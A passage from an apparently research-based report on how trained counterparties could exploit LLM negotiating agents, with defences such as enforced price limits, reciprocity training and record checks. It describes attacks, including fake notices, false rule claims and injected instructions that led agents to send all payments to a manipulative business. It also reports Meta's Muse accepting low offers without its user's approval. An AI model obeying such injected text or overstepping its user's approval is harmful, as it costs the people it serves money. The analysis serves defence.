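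If it does, the language-model results apply to only some of what a counterparty might try. Many of the worst losses in the profit-driven study probably came from false claims about the rules or from messages posing as official notices. A model that reliably ranks its instructions should resist the fake notices, and perhaps some of the false claims. But a buyer who refuses every offer until the price falls to 40 gives the seller no instructions. To resist that buyer, the seller must judge how long to hold out, and training against prompt injection does not teach that.

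### Adversarial training for negotiators

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* recommends adversarial training and self-play to address the weaknesses it found. Several researchers have since trained negotiators to be firmer, but none seems to have retrained an agent on the attacks that beat it and then tested it against a re-optimised attack.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small language models became more selective after training. They turned down more bad proposals, held on to good positions, and conceded mainly on points of little value to them. But in some negotiations they repeated nearly identical proposals until the other side walked away, the same problem Lewis and colleagues had in 2017. An opponent trained against these models might struggle to overcome their firmness, or it might find a new way around it.

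Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against sellers that begged, insulted it or refused to yield. These sellers followed fixed instructions and did not learn from the buyer's replies, so they are closer to stored attacks than to new ones. A seller that later trained against three frozen copies of the buyer was a harder test, and the buyer's earlier training did not protect it.

Chawla and colleagues trained an agent against the stubborn negotiator that the 2017 method had produced, but they did not then train an opponent against the new agent.

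In *IB-RL*, Wang and colleagues train the two sides of a negotiation together, as separate policies, because a negotiator trained against one frozen partner can do well against that partner, and even against a leading model it never trained with, but lose its advantage against a copy of itself. Success against one held-out opponent is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Joint training gives each side an opponent that keeps changing, but the Go programs also trained against opponents that improved with them and still had their blind spot.

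A convincing test would freeze the retrained negotiator and train at least two new counterparties against it. One should start from the old attacker and the other from a model that has never learned the old attack, because in Go these two starting points exposed different weaknesses. The number of negotiations each one needed would show how much harder the defence had made it to attack the negotiator.

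The tester would also have to measure how the negotiator treats ordinary customers, because a seller that rejects every offer leaves an attacker with no profit. The test should include honest buyers with a range of budgets, some of whom can't pay much above the seller's cost, and record how many worthwhile deals still go through.

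## Bargaining policies that limit what an opponent can gain

Retraining can make an attack harder to find, but the owner never knows whether one remains. The owner can also limit how much an opponent gains from a successful attack. Software outside the language model can block bad terms even if the model has agreed to them, and an agent that retaliates against greedy demands can make them unprofitable.

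### A limit the model cannot override

Most experiments give a language model its reservation value only in its instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave buyers a budget and sellers a wholesale cost, and told both to reject any deal outside those limits. Some buyers still exceeded their budgets, and some sellers sold below cost.

Stricter wording doesn't always keep an agent within its limit. Bergemann and colleagues presented the limit as a critical rule and told each agent to calculate its gain before every decision. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 still agreed to sell at a loss 2.3% of the time on average, and far more often against o3.

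*Agent Contracts* (2026), which deals with limits on computing resources, calls instructions like these soft enforcement. Under hard enforcement, a separate program monitors the agent and halts it when it breaches a limit, with or without its cooperation. The monitor acts only after a breach because nobody knows how much computing a model's reply will use until the model finishes it. A program that enforces a price limit can act earlier, by checking an acceptance before it is sent.

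The program must distinguish binding offers from chat. Bergemann and colleagues' agents used one command to send messages and separate commands to make or answer offers. A seller's software can check the price in each offer or acceptance and block any that are below cost. A price the model mentions in chat is not binding, provided both sides have agreed that only the formal commands count.

In Wang and colleagues' game of dividing 100, a target that can't accept less than its cost of 30 leaves the counterparty at most 70. After subtracting its own cost of 30, the counterparty gains at most 40, compared with the 65 it gained from GPT-OSS-120B. In a sale, the counterparty can gain at most the whole surplus, *b* − *s*, because no price below *s* can go through.

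This cap holds against every attack, including undiscovered ones, but it guarantees very little. A counterparty trained to ask for 95 would at first get nothing. One retrained against the cap would ask for 70 and could still gain all 40, leaving the target with zero instead of a loss of 25.

An owner can also give the model a stricter limit than the real one. Zhu and colleagues told all their buyers to get the lowest possible price, but buyers with large budgets tended to settle early. Those with smaller budgets got bigger discounts on the same products. But a stricter limit also rules out some worthwhile deals.

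### Prices that ignore the conversation

A formula can set the price and leave only the wording to the language model. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, uses simulated opponents of this kind. A program chooses the action (offer, accept or reject) and the price, which the model must state exactly. Nguyen and colleagues' freight broker works the same way. Its formula doesn't take the carrier's messages as input, so a fake notice or a false claim about the rules can't change its offers.

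A carrier can still learn to wait for the broker's last offer. Suppose the broker's range for a load runs from $2,000 to $2,300, with a target rate of $2,150. For this load, the formula sets β at 0.4, so the broker makes most of its concessions late. It offers $2,027 in round five, $2,115 in round nine and $2,150 in round ten, the final round. A carrier that knows this waits until round ten and gets half the range, unless a market update moves the target rate first. In the main simulations, the broker kept 69% of the range on average when it reached a deal. Those carriers followed fixed scripts, so a carrier trained against the broker could probably do better.

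Nguyen and colleagues also tested a broker whose prices came from a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. It kept less of the range in completed deals than the formula did (64% against 69%), but it closed deals much more often with hardline carriers, which left in round eight unless the broker had covered 60% of its range. The formula closed 4.4% of these negotiations (two out of 45), and the language model closed 32.9%. The formula's target rate was normally 50% of the range, so it could rarely have met the hardliners' terms, even though the broker was allowed to pay more.

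### What a fixed price costs

The simplest firm policy is a fixed price. Take the seller with a cost of 40, and suppose it knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80. The seller names a price *p* and accepts nothing less. The buyer accepts if the good is worth at least *p* to it, which has a probability of (80 − *p*) ÷ 40. The seller's average gain is therefore

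(*p* − 40) × (80 − *p*) ÷ 40

This is highest at a price of 60, where the seller gains 20 from half of the buyers, or 10 on average.

The average buyer values the good at 60, so if every buyer got the good, the two sides would together gain 20 on average. At a price of 60, the half who refuse have values between 40 and 60, with an average of 50. Their deals would have created an average surplus of 10, so across all buyers the fixed price loses 5 of the possible 20. The table repeats the calculation for other prices.

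| Fixed price | Deals closed | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Average gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 75% | 7.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 60 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 70 | 25% | 7.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |

A counterparty gains nothing by practising against this seller, because no message or delay changes the price. Even a buyer who knows the seller's cost must pay 60 or leave. The seller that concedes to 40 closes every deal, but earns nothing from buyers who have learned to wait. Resisting exploitation therefore means losing some deals, in this case half of them.

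A cleverer haggling policy would not avoid this cost, because a standard result in auction theory implies that no fixed policy can earn this seller more than 10 on average if buyers respond to it optimally. If the seller sometimes sells at 50, buyers who would have paid 60 learn to get that price too. Cutting the price from 60 to 50 brings in another quarter of the buyers at a gain of 10 each, which adds 2.5 to the average. But the seller earns 10 less from each of the half who would have paid 60, which subtracts 5.

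A seller can earn more by haggling with buyers who have not learned its policy, because it can charge each buyer a different price. Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's bargaining this way. As a seller, o3 started with a high price and then lowered it, and it took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% against a copy of itself.

A seller can keep some of this advantage by haggling above an enforced floor of 60. An optimised buyer would push the price down only to 60, the same as the fixed price, while an ordinary buyer might pay more. The seller would still lose everyone who values the good at less than 60. It would also need a good estimate of what buyers will pay. If their values ran from 40 to 60, a floor of 60 would leave it with almost no sales.

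### Reciprocity and Advantage Alignment

A seller that meets a greedy buyer repeatedly can treat that buyer worse next time. The standard model for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Piche and colleagues used, both players score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other scores 0.

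Tit-for-tat, a well-known policy for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, an opponent that always defects against tit-for-tat scores 14, while one that always cooperates scores 30. Tit-for-tat never changes, but an opponent that practises against it learns to cooperate in every round except the last, when defecting brings no punishment and raises the opponent's total to 32.

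Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce greedy players in such games. It makes a move more likely if the player's own advantage, the comparison with an average score described earlier, is positive. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) changed the training to encourage reciprocity.

Duque and colleagues assume that the opponent is also learning to earn more, and that it chooses a move more often the better that move pays. The agent can then influence the opponent's behaviour by changing what each move earns it. The new training gives each of the agent's moves this credit:

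credit = own advantage now + *w* × opponent's advantage now × sum of own past advantages

The weight *w* determines how much the added term matters, and recent rounds count for more in the sum. The table shows how the term changes the probability of a move.

| | Move helps the opponent | Move hurts the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has done well so far | More likely | Less likely |
| Agent has done badly so far | Less likely | More likely |

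Suppose a generous move loses the agent 1 and gains the opponent 2, and *w* is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 3, the credit is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and the agent becomes more likely to be generous in that situation. If they add up to −3, the credit is −4, and it becomes less likely to be generous. Over many games, the agent learns to be generous to opponents that have treated it well and less generous to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

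Training requires both sides' rewards, which are easy to get in a simulation, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player would see.

### New opponents trained against the reciprocal agent

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and used it in the coin game with private rock-paper-scissors hands described earlier. The agent played about half of its training games against older versions of itself, because agents that train only against their latest version can do badly against earlier ones. The researchers repeated the training eight times.

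The table shows average points per round for the resulting agents, greedy agents (trained only on their own score), and cooperative agents (trained on the two players' total).

| Agent | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperative agents do best among themselves, but a greedy agent takes most of their gains. The Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the benefit of cooperation and lose only slightly to greedy opponents.

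Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new Qwen opponents against them, rewarding each opponent only for its own score. Averaged over eight runs, the new opponents failed to get ahead and learned to cooperate. The same kind of training had taught Qwen to exploit both GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B. Against GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen began to gain at the target's expense after about 50 training steps, averaged over three runs.

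This is stronger evidence than replaying old attacks would give, because the opponents trained against the finished agent. But they all started from the same small model and used the same training method. In Go, some defences held against one line of attackers but failed against an attacker with a different starting point. Piche and colleagues do not offer a worst-case guarantee, and the greedy agents in the table already do slightly better than the Advantage Alignment agents they play.

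The training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. With the same settings, all three runs on another open model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down, and the model began to produce malformed text. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the coin game.

The coin game suits reciprocity better than most bargaining does. The same two players meet repeatedly, and both players' hands and requests are revealed after each round, so lies are detected immediately. In an ordinary sale, the seller may never learn what the good was worth to the buyer. A buyer that deals only once, or returns under another name, also escapes punishment.

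Cooperation also benefits both sides less when only the price is at stake. It can nearly double both players' scores in the coin game, but in a haggle over price alone, the seller can reward a reasonable buyer only by charging less than it could have, and can punish a greedy one only by charging more or refusing to sell. If it refuses, it loses its own share of the surplus too. A frozen seller has one advantage here, because its software will carry out the punishment every time, and a buyer that practises against it will learn this.

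### Random and frequently changed policies

Nobody seems to have tested random pricing, frequent policy changes, verification or human approval in bargaining against a counterparty trained to evade them, and the case for these defences rests mostly on argument.

Choosing prices at random does not help a seller, even though random play makes a player impossible to exploit in rock-paper-scissors. In the earlier example, a seller that charges 50 half the time and 70 the other half earns 7.5 on average, less than the 10 it would earn at a fixed price of 60. It does even worse if the buyer can keep asking for a new price. If the seller draws each price uniformly from 50 to 70, the lowest of four prices is 54 on average.

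*FishBargain* (2025) describes a seller's agent for an online flea market. The agent draws its counter-offers at random between an upper and a lower bound, a method its designers chose for simplicity. A patient buyer might exploit this by asking for new offers until one came near the lower bound.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a partly random broker. It matched the carrier's concessions, but when the carrier barely moved, it still conceded with a probability of 30% in each round. It reached a deal with 26.1% of the hardline carriers, compared with about 5% for the formula. The carriers did not learn from these negotiations, but a carrier trained against this broker would probably learn to stall, because stalling sometimes earns a concession and conceding costs money.

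Language models already vary their replies, and this did not protect GPT-5 nano.

Changing the policy often is better justified, because the counterparty may have to retrain after each change. Updates to the Go program KataGo stopped the original attacker, though the attacker regained much of its success after further training.

A policy that changes in response to its counterparties creates a new risk because they can influence the changes. If a seller lowers its fixed price whenever sales fall, for example, a large buyer could refuse good deals for a week and then buy at the lower price. Piche and colleagues mention an earlier method, ShapeLLM, which language models used in simple repeated games to steer their opponents towards exploitable behaviour. An owner can reduce this risk by basing changes on information that the counterparty doesn't control. Nguyen and colleagues' broker, for example,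 is designed to take its target rates from a pricing model that follows the market.

### Checking claims before acting on them

Several of the lies that worked in bargaining experiments were easy to check. GPT-OSS-120B knew the rules of the coin game but accepted Qwen's false claims about which hand wins. Piche and colleagues observed that it used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider whether Qwen might be deceiving it. In Wang and colleagues' games, one counterparty misstated how the software calculates each side's surplus. A short program that applied the real formula to every offer would have shown the target that it was about to accept a loss.

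A second language model may be a poor substitute for such a program. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) reports that a language model acting as judge approved four of five messages that a simple text-matching rule would have caught. Five messages is a very small sample, but a plausible reason for the failure is that a judge built from the same model as the writer shares its blind spots.

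Other claims need outside evidence. A seller can ask for a written quote when a buyer mentions a cheaper offer, but it usually can't find out how much the buyer can pay. The safest policy is to ignore unverified claims when setting the price, though this turns away some honest buyers who can't pay more. The only direct evidence for asking for proof is the correlation found in the $100 persuasion game.

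### Human approval

A person reviewing each deal would probably notice a good being sold for half its cost, but an enforced limit would block that sale more cheaply. Human review is therefore more useful for unusual terms that the software can't value, such as a promise of free repairs.

Reviewing every deal is impractical for a busy firm. A brokerage that negotiates 5,000 rates a day would need 83 hours of staff time each day to spend one minute on each. It would have to review only some deals, and a counterparty could learn which ones staff skip. If staff review every sale below 50, an optimised buyer will settle at 50. The seller does better than it would at 40, but the review threshold then acts as another price floor.

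Reviewers can learn more by looking at many deals together. A single sale at 50 looks harmless, but a buyer who pays exactly 50 in every deal has probably found the threshold. Reviewers would need the full negotiation records to see how the buyer found it, because an agent's own account can be misleading, as GPT-4o's ratings of its deals were in the anchoring experiment.

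## What a counterparty would need to train against a deployed agent

The trained counterparties described so far practised under laboratory conditions. Researchers could run the target as often as they liked, and the score came back at once. A trader who wanted to do this to a working agent would need five things:

- access to the agent or a close copy
- enough practice sessions
- a payoff it can measure
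- a target that stays the same while it learns
- enough extra profit per deal to repay the effort

The payoff is usually the easiest requirement to meet, because most traders know what they earned on a sale. Measuring it is harder when a contract includes something like a warranty, whose cost appears years later. Market prices also move, so a trader may credit a tactic for a gain that came from the market.

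### Four kinds of access

A trader with a copy of the target's weights, such as those OpenAI publishes for GPT-OSS-120B, can run the target privately without limit. The trader can also read the probability of each possible next word, and so may see, before any deal has closed, that a message makes acceptance slightly more likely.

Most attacks need less than this. Wang and colleagues accessed all six of their target models through OpenRouter, a service that rents access to many companies' models, and their search didn't use any model's internals. A trader who knows which model an agent runs on can often rent the same one.

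A counterparty may even be able to rent the finished agent. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an assistant that negotiates for its users and pays with their cards. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. A merchant could open an account, send its own Muse to a test version of its shop and watch what it buys. This copy would include Meta's hidden instructions, which a model rented on its own would lack.

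If the trader can't get a copy, it can only practise in real deals.

| Access | What may differ from the deployed agent | What limits practice |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Instructions, private limits, surrounding software | Computing power |
| Unlimited queries to the same model | Instructions, private limits, surrounding software | Fees |
| An account with the same product | The real user's budget, preferences and history | Subscription limits |
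| Live dealing only | Nothing | Real money, rate limits, identity checks |

### How a copy can mislead

Two agents built on the same model can bargain very differently. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, the patience written into the instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. Both sides knew those patience settings, whereas a real operator would keep them secret. The experiment also left out protections that deployed procurement agents have, such as cost databases, approval rules and human sign-off, so a tactic that works on the bare model may fail against the full system.

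The copy may also have the wrong reservation value. Suppose a buyer practises on a seller whose minimum is 40 and learns to insist on 40. If the real seller's minimum is 55, there is no deal. But the buyer could practise on copies with many different minimums and learn to keep refusing until the offers stop falling. That works on either seller, so a secret minimum gives little protection to an agent that concedes all the way down to it.

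A trader can also do most of its practice on a copy of the agent and finish on the real one. Testing the four best prompts in 20 live negotiations each would take only 80 sessions. But prompts that work on the copy may all fail against the real agent, just as the Go attacker mostly failed when it played programs it had not trained against.

### What practice costs

Wang and colleagues' search takes about 1,200 negotiations, assuming 20 sessions for each prompt variant. If each negotiation costs 10 cents in model fees, a plausible figure for ten short messages, the search costs $120. At the same rate, the roughly 9,600 games that Qwen played before it began to exploit GPT-5 nano would cost $960, plus the hardware for training. The negotiations can run in parallel, so either could be finished quickly.

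Live practice is much slower. Running 1,200 negotiations takes four months at ten a day and more than three years at one a day, by which time the operator will probably have replaced the model. An operator can also cap sessions per account. A trader could open more accounts, but this is expensive if the operator checks company registrations and bank details first. It is easier on a second-hand marketplace that asks for little more than an email address.

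Live sessions also cost money, because most of the variants tried in a search are worse than the trader's usual approach. If each session costs the trader an average of $20 in lost profit and staff time, the total is $24,000. The table shows how many later deals the trader would need to recover that amount.

| Type of deal | Extra gain per deal | Deals to repay practice on a copy ($120) | Deals to repay live practice ($24,000) |
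|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand item | $2.68 | 45 | 8,956 |
| Truckload of freight | $57 | 3 | 422 |
| $50,000 supply contract, on terms 3% better | $1,500 | 1 | 16 |

The first gain comes from Anthropic's office market, described below. The second comes from the earlier freight example and is the difference between a carrier that gets half of the broker's range and one that gets the average 31%. The third is an assumption. None of them measures what a trained counterparty has earned from a deployed agent.

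Supply contracts look the most profitable, but a supplier that renews one contract a year can't practise on live deals. One search would need about 1,200 negotiations. That is almost half the total for the manufacturer Honeywell, which has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations according to *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, a page by Pactum, which sells negotiating agents. Freight is better suited to this training, because a carrier that negotiates 40 loads a day would reach 1,200 in a month without doing anything unusual. A software company that bargains for hundreds of suppliers could also pool their experience.

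Chance makes live practice even harder. Suppose prices vary with a standard deviation of 10% for reasons unrelated to the trader's tactics. By the usual statistical standards, with 20 sessions per variant the trader could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% or more. Detecting a 3% improvement would take about 175 sessions per variant. A search on live deals would therefore find large weaknesses but miss most small ones.

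### Agents that buy for companies

Companies already use agents to negotiate with their suppliers. Liang and Xu mention Pactum, which has worked for Walmart, and three other vendors whose customers include Boeing and BP. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) adds Maersk and Vodafone.

These agents mostly handle contracts too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. Fortune (2021) quotes a Pactum founder as saying that Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability per supplier deal. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Pactum said its technology had negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once and saved an average of 3%. Pactum now says that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software and typically cut costs by 1% to 7%. These are the vendor's own figures, but they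 suggest how much suppliers might hope to win back. A busy purchasing department could also easily miss a loss of a few percent on a small contract.

Pactum's customers set the limits and approvals, and their staff handle exceptions, so a supplier could not talk the agent into just any price. Pactum also reports that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. They may have liked the speed or found the software easier to bargain with, and the survey result doesn't distinguish the two.

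### Agents that buy for consumers

Meta, OpenAI and other companies are releasing agents that shop for consumers. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some retailers, including Amazon, have shut these agents out. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* describes similar restrictions at eBay. Glossy reports that Amazon won a court order to keep out Perplexity's agents.

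These barriers limit anyone who wants to use a shopping agent to practise against a retailer, but they don't protect shopping agents from the retailers that let them in. Such a retailer can practise without false accounts or rate limits, because every customer who sends an agent starts a new session. The sessions could come quickly, since Muse had 3 million downloads within weeks of its release, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026).

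Online shops already test several versions of a page and keep the one that sells best. If many visitors are copies of the same agent, this testing optimizes the page against that fixed agent, even if nobody at the shop intends it. This seems more likely to happen first than any other way a counterparty might come to be trained against a deployed agent.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation, suggests that a shop might discover an advantage in replying first. Customers' agents in the simulation ordered from agents representing restaurants and building contractors. They chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as replying late. Even GPT-4.1, the model that compared proposals most, chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third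 13.3%. A business that varied its response time would notice a difference this large within a few dozen customers. A price limit in the customer's software wouldn't help, because the first proposal can be within the limit and still be a poor choice.

Bansal and colleagues also wrote manipulative business descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Because the tactics were written by hand and no agent on either side learned from earlier deals, the results show only how the models handled familiar tricks. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

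### Unequal agents in Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees during a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the office chat system, each with $100 to spend. Nobody had to approve the deals, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

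Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic cautions that the estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

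The people with the weaker agent did not notice. The average fairness rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

These results show unequal skill. No agent had practised against another, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. But the ratings suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on its customers to report exploitation, since people whose agents got worse prices were just as content.

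Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices, after adjusting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. Wang and colleagues got large gains by changing a prompt, but their search tried dozens of prompts and kept the most profitable, while Anthropic's participants each wrote one set of instructions without testing it.

### No public record of trained exploitation

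Nobody appears to have publicly documented a counterparty trained by reinforcement learning or automated search to exploit a deployed negotiating agent. The documented failures of deployed agents have other causes.

In some cases, people outwitted an agent by hand. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shopkeeping agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock. This was a little like a search, because several people tried things on one agent, but no program was learning from the results.

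An agent can also fail without a hostile counterparty. Bot Mutiny recounts that Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, told the Guardian Muse had negotiated for him on Facebook Marketplace and accepted very low offers without his approval. The buyer of his keyboard thought he was talking to Robb, so he can't have been trying to exploit a machine.

The closest thing to deliberate exploitation at scale happened in a contest where researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by people from over 40 countries. PYMNTS reports that one successful entry used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their private positions. An entry built to be ruthless did badly because opponents kept walking away. The contest shows that people will attack other agents when they have a reason to, but the opposing agents were not protecting anyone's money.

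The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that exploitation isn't happening. A trader who found a profitable tactic would want to keep it secret, and the operator might see only a few slightly disappointing deals. Still, many consumer agents are only months old, and most suppliers negotiate too rarely to practise in live negotiations, so trained exploitation may well be rare so far.

### What an operator could find in its records

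An operator should keep records of the deals its software blocked as well as those that closed. In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers in 13 negotiations, although it knew its own value or cost. Safeguards stopped all 13, so none would have appeared in a list of completed deals. Blocked acceptances scattered among many counterparties are probably the agent's own mistakes, but a cluster around one counterparty may mean that counterparty has found a way to exploit the agent.

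Limits don't block bad deals that fall within them. To find those, the operator can compare each counterparty's prices with what others get for similar goods at about the same time. With 2,000 suppliers, a test with the usual 5% error rate would flag about 100 of them by chance. Flagging a supplier only when its average is four standard errors above normal should produce less than one false alarm. If prices again vary by 10%, this rule would flag a supplier that consistently gets 20% more after 4 deals, but one that gets 3% more only after about 180. Small, steady exploitation is therefore about as hard for the operator to notice as it was for the counterparty to discover in live deals.

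Live practice should leave traces. The operator might see many abandoned negotiations from one account or several linked accounts that differ slightly in wording or timing, and then a long run of deals that all end the same way. A counterparty that practised on a copy would skip this stage and might get excellent terms from its first deal.

Good terms alone don't prove exploitation, since the counterparty may be a skilled negotiator or have better offers elsewhere. The operator can check by sending a random tenth of each counterparty's negotiations to a second agent, built on a different model but with the same price limits. A counterparty that does well only against the main agent has probably learned that agent's habits. The operator can also run a similar test without a second agent by comparing results before and after a model update, because an advantage that depends on the old model's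 habits should shrink as soon as that model is replaced. Neither test is conclusive, because two models can share a weakness.

All these checks require someone to see many deals together. Muse keeps a record of everything it does, but each user's record shows only their own purchases, and a shop that took an extra dollar from each of a million users would give none of them much reason to look. Meta could compare purchases across users, but according to Constantin, it also plans a confidential version of Muse whose activity it can't observe. That would protect users' privacy but make this kind of exploitation much harder to detect.
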